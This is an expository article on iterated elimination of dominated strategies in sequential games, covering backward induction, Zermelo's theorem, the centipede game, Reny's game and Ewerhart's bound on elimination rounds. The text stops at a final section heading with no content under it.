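# How many rounds of eliminating dominated strategies a sequential game needs, and how many an agent can be assumed to perform

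## What a round of elimination is

Iterated elimination of dominated strategies is a method in game theory for working out how a game will end if its players reason well. An analyst compares each player's plans, deletes every plan that another plan of the same player makes pointless, and then repeats the process on the smaller game that remains, since more plans may have become pointless. The method applies both to games in which the players move at the same time and to sequential games, such as chess, in which they take turns.

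Mathematicians can prove how many rounds of deletion a sequential game requires before only one result remains possible. How many rounds a player can be assumed to carry out, whether the player is a person or an AI system, is an empirical question. The evidence is easy to misread because the word "depth" covers at least three different quantities.

### Game trees, strategies and payoff tables

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. Play starts at the root, one player chooses a branch at each branching point, and every path ends in a leaf that lists a payoff for each player. The payoffs need only rank the endings. Bonanno (2015) explains in *Game Theory*, an open textbook, that payoffs of 10 and 5 mean that the player prefers the first ending to the second, and any other two numbers in the same order would mean the same. A game has perfect information if each player, when moving,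 knows all the earlier moves, as in chess but not poker.

A strategy specifies a move at every point where the player might have to move. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, illustrate this with a sequential version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 chooses heads or tails, player 2 sees the choice and then makes his own, and player 1 wins if the two match. Player 2 has two moves but four strategies: always choose heads, always choose tails, copy player 1, or do the opposite.

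The plan must cover even those points in the game that it prevents play from reaching. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) describes a game in which player 1 can end play at once by choosing X, or can choose W and perhaps get to move again, in which case she picks Y or Z. "X, then Y" and "X, then Z" count as two strategies, although both end the game before she can choose Y or Z. Counting them separately affects elimination.

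Any two-player tree can be rewritten as a table with a row for each of player 1's strategies and a column for each of player 2's. Each cell gives the payoffs when those two strategies are played against each other. Strategies are eliminated from this table. An outcome is a distinct combination of payoffs, so chess has three outcomes (a win for White, a win for Black, and a draw), even though a game can end in many different positions. Chess is also strictly competitive, which means that it has two players with opposite preferences over the outcomes. Zero-sum games, where one player's gain equals the other's loss, are the standard case.

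### Dominance, rounds and solved games

A player who uses strategy a while the opponents use the combination of strategies t receives the payoff u(a, t). Strategy a strictly dominates strategy b if u(a, t) > u(b, t) for every t. It weakly dominates b if u(a, t) ≥ u(b, t) for every t and u(a, t) > u(b, t) for at least one t. If u(a, t) = u(b, t) for every t, the strategies are equivalent for that player and neither dominates the other.

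Bonanno's example of weak dominance comes from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a $100,000 prize. If the opponent steals, a contestant gets nothing either way. If the opponent splits, stealing brings $100,000 and splitting brings $50,000. Stealing therefore weakly dominates splitting for a contestant who cares only about her own money. Bonanno adds that a fair-minded contestant may rank the outcomes differently, which can remove or reverse the dominance. An analyst who misjudges the players' preferences will therefore delete the wrong strategies.

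Each round simultaneously deletes every player's strategies that are weakly dominated in what remains of the game. The game is solved once all the remaining strategies give the same outcome. Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, calls a game dominance solvable in k steps if k such rounds solve it. The definition must allow more than one surviving strategy per player, since equivalent strategies such as "X, then Y" and "X, then Z" never eliminate each other.

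Some games never reach the solved state. Suppose that only one player moves, and that she is indifferent between an ending that gives the other player 1 and an ending that gives him 0. Neither of her strategies dominates the other, so neither is eliminated and both outcomes remain. Apt and Simon present a larger game in which one deletion is possible and the procedure then stalls. The cause is a relevant tie, meaning that the player who must move is indifferent between two different endings that the move can lead to. Strictly competitive games don't have this problem, because when one player is indifferent between two endings, the opponent is too, and both endings count as the same outcome.

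### The draw-or-pass game

In a very small example, player 1 either ends the game in a draw or passes. If player 1 passes, player 2 decides who wins. The table below lists the payoffs, player 1's first, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| | Player 2 would give player 1 the win | Player 2 would take the win |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 draws** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 passes** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

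In the first round, player 2's two strategies give him the same payoff if player 1 draws. If she passes, he gets 1 by taking the win and −1 by giving it away. Giving the win away is therefore weakly dominated, and we eliminate it (the left-hand column). Player 1 keeps both her strategies, because passing is better for her if player 2 would give the win away and drawing is better if he would take it.

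In the second round, only the right-hand column is left. Drawing now gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and passing gives her −1, so passing is eliminated. One cell remains, and the game ends in a draw after two rounds of elimination. Two is the minimum because passing is a good strategy against an opponent who might throw the game away, and only the first round rules out such an opponent.

Strict dominance would eliminate nothing here. Player 2's strategies tie in the top row, so neither is strictly better than the other, and each of player 1's strategies is better in one column. More generally, two strategies that differ at a single point in the tree give the same result whenever play misses that point. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) uses this fact to link trees and tables. If the opponents can keep play away from that point, the two strategies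 tie in some column of the table, so neither strictly dominates the other.

Sequential Matching Pennies has the same difficulty in a milder form. Player 2 always wins by doing the opposite of what player 1 did. This strategy strictly dominates copying player 1, which always loses, but not "heads in either case" or "tails in either case", each of which loses against only one of player 1's choices. Weak dominance eliminates all three in one round, which is why the results on sequential games concern weak dominance.

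Despite this gain, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies*, call the procedure less appealing than eliminating strictly dominated strategies, since a weakly dominated strategy is still a best response to some belief. If player 2 were certain that player 1 would draw, he would have no reason before the game to prefer one of his plans to the other. He has a reason to delete the losing plan only if he thinks player 1 might pass.

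### Why a round deletes everything at once

The result of eliminating weakly dominated strategies also depends on the order of deletion, which is why a round needs a fixed definition. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, player 1 can choose B, which ends the game with 3 for each player, or A, which gives player 2 the move. Player 2 can then choose D, which ends the game with 1 each, or C, which returns the move to player 1. Player 1 then chooses between E, which gives her 2 and player 2 0, and F, which gives her 0 and player 2 2.

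Any plan that begins with A gives player 1 a payoff of at most 2, so B strictly dominates all such plans. One full round deletes them, which solves the game. Strict dominance sometimes eliminates strategies in sequential games, typically when one early move is better than anything that could follow another.

An analyst who deletes strategies one at a time can delete a move prescribed by backward induction, the method of solving a tree from its last moves to its first. Suppose the analyst first deletes only the plan "A, then E". Player 1 can then reach player 2 only through "A, then F", against which C gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and D gives him 1, so the analyst deletes D next. Backward induction prescribes D because player 1 would choose E after C, leaving player 2 with 0. The predicted outcome is still 3 for each player, but the account of what player 2 would have done has changed.

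Full rounds remove such ambiguity. They are not obviously the fastest schedule, because, as Østerdal observes, deleting everything in round one does not guarantee the most deletions from round two onwards. But he proves that in a class of games that includes all strictly competitive ones, the outcomes left after k full rounds are always among those left after k rounds of partial deletion. In these games, then, no schedule of partial deletion reaches a single outcome sooner, and the number of full rounds depends on the game rather than on the analyst's choices.

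### Three kinds of depth

A player who "thinks three steps ahead" might be carrying out three rounds of elimination, holding a third-order belief about rationality, or using lookahead, which here means working through three future moves before she chooses. The order of a belief is the number of times "believes" applies to the claim of rationality, so "I believe that he believes that I believe that he is rational" is a third-order belief.

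The draw-or-pass game takes two rounds of elimination. Player 1 needs one order of belief, since she has to believe that player 2 is rational enough to take a win. She also has to look one move beyond her own. Player 2 needs no belief about player 1, because he has already seen her pass when he moves.

Adding a hundred forced moves between the pass and player 2's decision does not change the table above, because a move with only one legal option creates no new strategies. The game still takes two rounds, and player 1 still needs one order of belief. But she now has to look 101 moves beyond her own to find out that the pass loses.

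In *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps*, Ewerhart (2000) proved that two rounds suffice for any finite, strictly competitive game of perfect information with three possible endings, of which chess is the famous example. Each round compares complete plans for an entire game, and no player can make that comparison by examining only the next few moves. More generally, Ewerhart showed in *Iterated Weak Dominance in Strictly Competitive Games of Perfect Information* that the number of outcomes caps the number of rounds in strictly competitive games "regardless of the length of the game tree".

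A much shorter game can need more rounds than chess. In the centipede game two players alternately stop or continue, the total payoff tends to grow as they continue, and each player would like to stop just before the other does. Apt and Simon work through a version with at most six moves. They first merge the plans that differ only at points the plans themselves rule out, which leaves four strategies per player. Elimination then takes six rounds, each of which removes exactly one strategy, and ends with player 1 stopping at once for a payoff of 1 to herself and 0 to player 2. (In an infinite version, according to *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023), no finite number of rounds is enough.)

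Rounds and orders of belief can also be high where there is nothing to look ahead to. Osborne gives a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players choose at the same time, player 1 among three actions and player 2 between two:

| | Player 2: Quiet | Player 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Quiet** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: X** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: Fink** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

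For player 1, Fink strictly dominates X, so X is eliminated first. Player 2's only reason to play Quiet was that it does better against X, so once X is gone, Fink dominates Quiet for him as well. Player 1's own Quiet becomes inferior only after player 2's Quiet is eliminated, because it then brings her 0 while Fink brings her 2. The elimination therefore takes three rounds. To rule out Quiet, player 1 has to believe that player 2 is rational and that he believes she is rational, which is two orders of belief. Her lookahead is zero because no move follows hers.

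In a table like this one, where every deletion relies on strict dominance, each further round corresponds to one further order of belief. Weak dominance breaks this correspondence, because a player who deletes a weakly dominated strategy must be rational given some belief and must also treat every surviving choice of his opponent as possible. Good play in a long game is poor evidence of how many rounds a player performs, because someone who finds the right move in the stretched draw-or-pass game has followed a line of 101 moves but has assumed only that the opponent wants to win.

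## Solving games from the end and by elimination, 1913 to 1997

In backward induction, the standard method for solving game trees, a player starts at the last move of a line of play and reasons back from there. The number of steps grows with the length of the game. Eliminating weakly dominated strategies usually leads to the same outcome and can take far fewer rounds. Between 1979 and 1997, game theorists worked out when the two methods lead to the same outcome.

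### Backward induction step by step

The analyst begins at a decision point where every move ends the game. The player who moves there will take the ending she likes best, so the analyst records that choice, writes its payoffs at the decision point and cuts off the moves below. The decision point is now an ending, and the analyst repeats the procedure on the smaller tree until only the root is left. The recorded choices form a full strategy for each player.

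Each decision point requires one comparison, but Apt and Simon observe that the branches leaving a point do not affect one another, so the analyst can work on them in any order or all at once. It therefore makes sense to count steps by level. One step settles every decision point that has only endings or settled points below it, so the number of steps equals the number of moves in the longest possible play. The draw-or-pass game takes two steps, one for player 2's choice and one for player 1's. With a hundred forced moves between those choices, it takes 102 steps, while elimination still takes two rounds.

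In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept due to Reinhard Selten, this holds from every decision point onwards, whether or not play gets there. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction generates exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game. The analyst can test one move at a time because, in a finite tree, a player who could gain by changing her whole plan from some point on could also gain by changing a single move.

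The ultimatum game shows the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium. Player 1 demands a whole-number percentage of some good, from 0 to 100. Player 2 either accepts and gets the rest, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. Suppose player 1 demands 60 and player 2 plans to reject anything higher. This is a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 would get nothing by demanding more and player 2 would lose 40 by rejecting. But if player 1 did demand 70, player 2 would lose 30 by rejecting, so backward induction rules out this threat.

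If player 1 demands 100, player 2 gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects. Player 1 therefore demands 100 if the analyst assumes that player 2 would accept, and 99 if the analyst assumes that he would reject. Backward induction gives these two solutions, with different payoffs, only because player 2's payoffs tie.

### Chess, from Zermelo to Kuhn

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess and found no backward induction in it, though textbooks often credit him with using it there to prove that chess has a solution. Zermelo assumed a finite number of positions but no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever, and he counted an endless game as a draw.

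Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without relying on ideas such as the perfect player. He argued that White can force a win from a position if there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a win for White and that contains a reply to every move Black might make. If no such set exists, White may still be able to postpone defeat forever, which amounts to a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win.

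Ernst Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a forced win takes, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. He argued that if a position occurred twice on the way to the win, White could have played at its first occurrence as she later played at its second, and won sooner. Dénes König objected in 1927 that Black need not play the same way both times. König also proved John von Neumann's conjecture that for each winning position there is a fixed number of moves within which the player can force the win. His result holds even on an infinite board, provided that each position allows only finitely many moves.

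László Kalmár dropped that proviso a year later and repaired Zermelo's argument by showing that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. Kalmár also clearly stated what game theorists now call Zermelo's theorem, that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a position in which both can avoid losing. In chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

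According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. A proof of this kind is short if every game must end. Suppose first that there are no draws. Working back from the final positions, we can label each position with the player who can force a win from it. If the player to move can reach a position already labeled with her name, the current position gets her label too. Otherwise it gets her opponent's. Every position, including the starting position, therefore gets a label.

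Chess has draws, so the analyst does the labelling twice. Counting draws as wins for Black shows that either White can force a true win or Black can force at least a draw. Counting them as wins for White shows that either Black can force a true win or White can force at least a draw. Together, these results leave exactly the three cases of the theorem. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends the theorem to all two-player games with alternating moves and finitely many stages.

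The theorem does not determine which of the three cases describes chess. Zermelo thought that chess would lose its character as a game if the exact answer for the starting position were known. The bounds of Zermelo, König and Kalmár limit the number of moves a player needs to complete a forced win, not the number of elimination rounds.

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players and whether or not their interests conflict, and that backward induction constructs one. Schwalbe and Walker also report that Kuhn's paper was the first to link Zermelo's name with induction, which may explain the later misattribution.

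### The centipede game and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

When players' interests need not conflict, backward induction can lead to outcomes that both players would like to avoid. The best-known example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. The six-move version that Apt and Simon use has the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if that player stops |
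|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 5, 3 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 4, 6 |
| Nobody stops | | 6, 5 |

At move 6, player 2 gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. Player 1 therefore gets 5 by stopping at move 5 and 4 by continuing, so she stops too. In the same way, stopping gives the player who is moving 4 rather than 3 at move 4, 3 rather than 2 at move 3, 2 rather than 1 at move 2, and 1 rather than 0 at move 1. After six steps, the solution is that both players would stop at every opportunity, so player 1 ends the game at once. She gets 1 and player 2 gets 0, although both would do better at any ending from move 3 onwards. Some game theorists take this as a reason to doubt subgame perfect equilibrium. People in laboratory experiments seldom stop at the first move.

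Elimination needs six rounds here because a plan cannot be weakly dominated while it is the only best reply to some surviving plan of the opponent. Any other plan does worse against that surviving plan. Never stopping is player 1's only best reply to a player 2 who never stops, since it gives her 6. Stopping at move 6 is player 2's only best reply to a player 1 who never stops. Stopping at move 5 is player 1's only best reply to a player 2 who stops at move 6, and so on back to the first move.

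At the start, only player 2's plan never to stop has no such support, because he never gains by continuing at move 6. The first round deletes that plan. Player 1's plan never to stop then loses its support and goes in the second round, and player 2's plan to stop at move 6 goes in the third. Each round deletes one plan, so a centipede game with two more moves needs two more rounds.

The finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar structure. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting then brings 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Now suppose the two play this game ten times, see the result each time and add up their payoffs. Both know from the start that there will be ten games.

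An analyst can solve the game one repetition at a time, even though it lacks perfect information because the two players choose simultaneously in each repetition. Both players defect in the tenth repetition, because neither can be punished or rewarded afterward. Their choices in the ninth therefore cannot influence the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too. After ten steps the analyst concludes that both players always defect and finish with 10 each, although they would have received 20 each by always cooperating. If player 2 saw player 1's choice before making his own in each repetition, the game would have perfect information, and backward induction would take twenty steps.

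Two repetitions are enough to show how the same dependence arises under elimination. Suppose player 2 plans to cooperate the first time and to cooperate again only if player 1 also cooperated the first time. Against this plan, player 1 gets 2 + 3 = 5 by cooperating and then defecting, but only 3 + 1 = 4 by defecting twice, so her early cooperation survives the first round. The same round deletes player 2's plan, because he always gains by switching from cooperation to defection in the last repetition. None of player 2's remaining plans reward early cooperation, so it always gives player 1 one point less than early defection, and the second round deletes it.

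Both games last because the players gain jointly by continuing, so a plan that continues for a long time can be the best reply to an opponent who does the same. Ewerhart proved that chess needs only two rounds of elimination, which is possible because its players have strictly opposed interests and so cannot gain jointly.

### Elimination in the order of backward induction

Hervé Moulin connected elimination with backward induction in 1979, in work on voting procedures, and Rodney Gretlein treated the connection more fully in 1983. Their result is that full rounds of elimination leave only the backward-induction outcome in trees of perfect information where no player is indifferent between two different outcomes.

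The connection is easiest to see if the analyst deletes strategies more slowly, one decision point at a time, as in Apt and Simon's detailed proof for games without relevant ties. The analyst takes the decision points in the order of backward induction. If backward induction selects move w at point v, the analyst deletes every strategy of the player moving at v that can reach v and then makes a different move.

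Each deleted strategy is weakly dominated by the strategy that is identical except that it plays w at v. The two strategies give the same result against any of the opponents' plans that keep play away from v. Other plans lead play to v, where each of the two moves leads to a single set of payoffs because the analyst has already dealt with everything below v. The player prefers the payoffs after w, since backward induction selected w and there are no relevant ties, so the modified strategy does better against these plans.

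The analyst may already have deleted the modified strategy. In a finite game, however, some surviving strategy does at least as well as the deleted one against each of the opponents' remaining strategies, so it can take the deleted one's place. After the analyst has dealt with the root, all remaining strategies lead to the backward-induction outcome, and the subgame perfect equilibrium is among them.

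A good test is the game from Osborne and Rubinstein in which eliminating strategies in a careless order removes the backward-induction move D. B and D end the game, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A, then E** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: A, then F** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: B (with E or F)** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Backward induction selects E, then D, then B. Following this order, the analyst deletes "A, then F", next C, and finally "A, then E", which leaves B and D. The plan "B, then F" also remains, because play never reaches the choice between E and F after B. The careless order, which starts with "A, then E", leaves B and C. This eliminates D and, with it, the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

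Backward induction takes three steps in this game, one for each level, against the single full round that elimination needs.

### What ties and order can change

Apt and Simon take their example of a relevant tie that stalls elimination from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook. Player 1 chooses between A and B. After A, player 2 picks L or R, and gets 0 either way. After B, player 1 picks C or D.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
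|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1: B, then C** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: B, then D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The plan "B, then D" is worse than "B, then C" in both columns, so the first round deletes it. No other strategy can be deleted, because player 2's payoff never depends on whether he picks L or R, and player 1 prefers A if player 2 would pick R but B if player 2 would pick L. Three outcomes remain. Backward induction does not give a single outcome either, but it leaves only two: 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2 if player 2 would pick R, and 1 for each if he would pick L.

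Player 2's indifference causes a problem here because player 1 is not indifferent. In 1997, Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels used this observation to define a condition they called transference of decision-maker indifference. It requires that whenever two of a player's strategies give her the same payoff, holding the others' strategies fixed, every other player's payoff is also unchanged by switching between the two. In symbols, if uᵢ(r, t) = uᵢ(s, t) for two strategies r and s of player i and a combination t of the others' strategies, then uⱼ(r, t) = uⱼ(s, t) for every player j.

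All strictly competitive games meet the condition. So do all games without relevant ties, because if one player alone changes her strategy, the ending can change only if she moves differently at one of her own decision points, and she is never indifferent between two endings that can follow such a point. Apt and Simon show that under this condition all subgame perfect equilibria of a finite tree have the same payoffs, so backward induction gives the same payoffs however ties are broken.

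The node-by-node proof shows only that some order of deletion succeeds, but Marx and Swinkels showed that every order does under their condition. As Koriyama and Núñez (2013) summarise the result in *Hybrid Procedures*, the strategies left after any order of deletion in a game of perfect information all give the backward-induction payoffs. Under a slightly stronger version of the condition, which also covers randomised strategies, any two complete eliminations leave the same game apart from redundant strategies. In Osborne and Rubinstein's game, one order leaves C and another leaves D, but each is redundant once player 1 has only B left, because player 2 then never moves.

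Without the condition, agreement among all the orders of elimination guarantees less than it seems to. Koriyama and Núñez give an example with simultaneous moves.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 3 | ½, −1 | ½, 4 |

Left strictly dominates Centre for player 2. Once Centre is gone, Middle weakly dominates Top and Bottom for player 1, and Left then beats Right. Every order of elimination ends with Middle and Left. Yet this pair is not a proper equilibrium, the concept that game theorists often use to carry backward induction over to payoff tables. In a proper equilibrium, players may slip, but they make mistakes that lose them more far less often than mistakes that lose them less. If player 1 plays Middle, player 2 loses less by playing Centre than by playing Right, so player 2 slips into Centre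 far more often than into Right. Player 1 then does better with Top than with Middle. Elimination doesn't account for these slips because it removes Centre first.

An analyst can also make the result depend less on the order of deletion by comparing strategies at individual points in the game tree. A strategy is conditionally dominated if, at some point it can reach, another strategy does better against all the opponents' plans that lead there. Chen and Micali (2012) prove in *The Order Independence of Iterated Dominance in Extensive Games* that the order of deleting conditionally dominated strategies does not affect which endings remain possible.

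These results about order settle where elimination ends up, but they leave open how many rounds it takes to get there.

### Reny's game

In 1992, Philip Reny published a game in which the number of elimination rounds differs from the number of backward-induction steps. Players A and B alternate moves, starting with A, and each can stop the game or go on. The payoffs for stopping, with A's listed first, are (2, 0) at move 1, (0, 1) at move 2, (1, 0) at move 3 and (0, 2) at move 4. If neither player stops, A gets 3 and B gets 0.

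Backward induction takes four steps. At move 4, B stops, because he gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going on. At move 3, A expects this and stops, because she gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going on. At move 2, B expects A to stop at move 3, so he stops and gets 1 rather than 0. At move 1, A gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going on, so she ends the game.

For elimination, merging equivalent plans as in the centipede game leaves each player with three.

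| | B stops at move 2 | B stops at move 4 | B never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stops at move 1** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **A stops at move 3** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **A never stops** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

The first round eliminates A's plan to stop at move 3, because it brings her at most 1 and she can get 2 by stopping at once. It also eliminates B's plan never to stop, because stopping at move 4 is never worse for him and is better if A never stops. A's plan never to stop survives this round because it is her best reply if B never stops.

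In the second round, A no longer faces that opponent. She now gains nothing by going on against either of B's remaining plans, so her plan never to stop is eliminated, and she ends the game at move 1 for a payoff of 2. Two rounds solve a game that backward induction solves in four steps. One round is not enough, because A's plan never to stop is still available after it.

The second round also deletes B's plan to stop at move 2, which is what backward induction prescribes for him. A's only other remaining plan is never to stop, and against it B gets 2 by waiting until move 4 but only 1 by stopping at move 2. The two methods disagree about what B would do after an unexpected first move, and the answer depends on what B can infer about A from that move. But they must agree on the payoffs, because Reny's game meets Marx and Swinkels's condition.

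Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2017), in *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?*, use the game to warn experimenters against counting levels of reasoning by backward induction. No belief about B could justify A's plan to go on and then stop at move 3, so a subject who carries it out is irrational, and the first round of elimination deletes the plan for that reason. Backward induction deletes it only in the fourth and final step, after deleting A's plan never to stop in step two. An experimenter who took late deletion as a sign of deeper reasoning would rank the irrational plan above the plan never to stop, which is a best reply to some opponent.

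In strictly competitive games, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of levels in the tree. The analyst can solve the game in that many rounds by following the order of backward induction and deleting the inferior moves of one level in each round. Østerdal's theorem implies that deleting every dominated strategy in each round takes no more rounds than this. The limit can be much higher than the number of rounds needed. In chess, backward induction takes one step for every move of the longest possible game, while Ewerhart's result requires only two rounds of elimination.

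## The bound that ignores the length of the game, 2000 to 2002

A finite, strictly competitive game of perfect information with n outcomes takes at most n − 1 rounds of elimination. Chess has three outcomes, so it takes at most two rounds. According to Østerdal, Ewerhart conjectured the general rule in 2000, when he proved the result for chess. Ewerhart published a proof in 2002, and Shimoji reported an independent one in an unpublished manuscript of 2001.

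A game with ten outcomes therefore takes at most nine rounds, however many moves it lasts. The game must be finite, so the theorem covers chess only if some rule eventually ends every game, such as a draw after a fixed number of moves without a capture or a pawn move. The players' interests must also be strictly opposed, which excludes the centipede game.

### Four outcomes in three rounds

For example, a game might have the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are player 1's payoffs. Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be as low as possible.

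Player 1 can stop at once for 3. If she continues, player 2 can stop for 2. If he also continues, player 1 chooses between 1 and 4. By backward induction, she would choose 4 at the end, so he would stop for 2. She therefore stops at once for 3.

For elimination, merging player 1's two plans to stop at once leaves three plans for her and two for player 2.

| Before round one | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
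|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 4** | 2 | 4 |

Stopping dominates player 1's plan in the middle row, because stopping gives her 3 and that plan gives her only 2 or 1. Her other two plans survive, because stopping is better if player 2 would stop and "continue, then 4" is better if he would continue. Both of player 2's plans also survive. Continuing is better for him if player 1 would go on to choose 1.

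| After round one | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 4** | 2 | 4 |

The first round eliminated that opposing strategy. If player 1 stops at once, player 2's plans tie. If she continues, he loses 2 by stopping and 4 by continuing, so the second round eliminates his plan to continue.

| After round two | Player 2 stops |
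|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 3 |
| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 4** | 2 |

Player 1 now loses by continuing, and round three deletes that plan.

| After round three | Player 2 stops |
|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 3 |

No deletion could have come sooner, because player 1 has a reason to continue only while player 2 might continue after her, and player 2 has a reason to continue only while she might choose 1.

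### The value of a position

Apt and Simon give a detailed version of Ewerhart's proof. The proof relies on the value of a position, which is the payoff player 1 can guarantee herself from there, whatever player 2 does. In a finite strictly competitive game of perfect information, player 2 can also hold her to this payoff. (Zermelo's theorem is the special case where the only possible outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss.) In the game above, the value is 3 at the starting position, 2 where player 2 moves, and 4 where player 1 chooses between 1 and 4.

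Elimination never changes the value of the whole game. Every equilibrium in these games gives player 1 exactly the value. If a round deletes her equilibrium plan, some surviving plan weakly dominates it. The surviving plan gives her at least as much against every plan of player 2, and therefore never gives him more than the deleted plan did. Against his equilibrium plan, it gives her the same payoff, because the deleted plan was already a best reply. Replacing the deleted plan with the surviving one therefore gives another equilibrium with the same payoffs. The same argument works for player 2.

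At any stage of the elimination, then, the value is one of the remaining outcomes. It is either the best remaining outcome for one of the players or strictly between the two players' best remaining outcomes.

In the first case, player 1 has a plan that guarantees her the best payoff still available. This plan weakly dominates all her plans without that guarantee, since it never gives her less and each of the others gives her less against at least one opposing plan. One round deletes all the plans without the guarantee, after which player 1 always gets the same payoff and the game is solved.

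If only two outcomes are left, the value is always one player's best remaining outcome, so one round is enough. With three or more, the value may lie between the two players' favorite outcomes, and then neither player can guarantee their favorite.

### Why two rounds then remove two outcomes

Let B be the highest payoff player 1 can still get, and suppose the value of the game is below B. The central lemma in the proof is that two more rounds of elimination delete all of player 2's remaining plans that allow player 1 to get B.

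We call one of these plans the loose plan. Player 1 has a plan that gets B against the loose plan and survives the next round, because some surviving plan always does at least as well as a deleted one.

Each position reached in the play between these two plans has a value in the original tree. This value is below B at the start and equals B at the end, so at some move it must rise from below B to B or more. The first such move goes from a position p to a position q.

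Player 2 must be the one who moves at p. If player 1 moved there and could reach a position with a value of B or more, p would itself have a value of at least B. Player 2's move to q is a blunder, because he could have held player 1 below B and no longer can. In the four-outcome game, with B equal to 4, the blunder is player 2's decision to continue, which raises the value from 2 to 4.

Player 2 could avoid the blunder with a careful plan, which is the same as the loose plan except that from p onwards it keeps player 1 from getting more than the value of p. But the careful plan may not yet dominate the loose one, because a blunder can turn out well if the opponent then plays badly. For example, player 2 did well by continuing against a player 1 who would choose 1.

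The next round removes such opponents. If a plan of player 1 reaches q against the loose plan and then gives her less than B, she could guarantee herself at least B from q onwards and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. This change never lowers her payoff, since no remaining pair of plans gives her more than B, and it raises her payoff against the loose plan. Her original plan is therefore weakly dominated, and the round deletes it.

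After that round, every surviving plan of player 1 that reaches p against the loose plan goes on to get B. The careful plan holds all of them below B, and it does exactly as well as the loose plan against opponents who never reach p. It now weakly dominates the loose plan, which the following round deletes if it is still there. (If an earlier round has already deleted the improved plan or the careful plan, a survivor takes its place.)

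This argument also holds with the players exchanged. The same two rounds therefore also delete player 1's plans that allow player 2 his favourite remaining outcome, so both extreme outcomes disappear.

If n outcomes remain, either one round solves the game or two rounds leave at most n − 2 outcomes. Repeating this uses at most one round for each outcome removed, so removing all but one takes at most n − 1 rounds, which is the bound. In the four-outcome game, two rounds removed outcomes 1 and 4. The value, 3, was then player 1's best remaining outcome, so one more round solved the game.

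The proof assesses positions in the original tree but compares plans in the shrinking table. Østerdal points out that a simpler argument by pruning the tree fails because the plans that survive a full round are not always the complete set of plans of some smaller tree. His own shorter proof avoids the problem by deleting fewer plans in each round.

### Long games with few outcomes

The lemma deals with all blunders of the same kind at once, wherever they occur in the tree. Giving away a win on move 3 crosses the same threshold as giving one away on move 90, and two rounds are enough to remove the plans that do either.

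In chess, the first round deletes every plan that can reach a position from which its player could force a win and then fail to win. The second deletes every remaining plan that can lead to a position from which the opponent can force a win, because all the opponent's surviving plans now win from there. If neither side can force a win from the starting position, only draws remain after both rounds. If either side can, one round is enough, because it deletes all of that side's plans that can fail to win.

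In a second example, the players face real decisions throughout a long game. They alternate for 100 moves, starting with player 1. At each of the first 99 moves, the player whose turn it is can stop the game for a draw. At move 100, player 2 chooses whether to win or lose. Backward induction takes 100 steps. In round one of elimination, player 2's plan never to stop and then to take the win weakly dominates all his others, because it gives him a draw if player 1 stops and a win if she doesn't. Round two eliminates player 1's plan never to stop, which would now lose. Her remaining plans stop at different moves, but they all lead to a draw.

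A centipede game with 100 moves, by contrast, takes 100 rounds. Each stopping point has its own payoffs, so the number of outcomes grows with the number of moves.

### Five outcomes in four rounds

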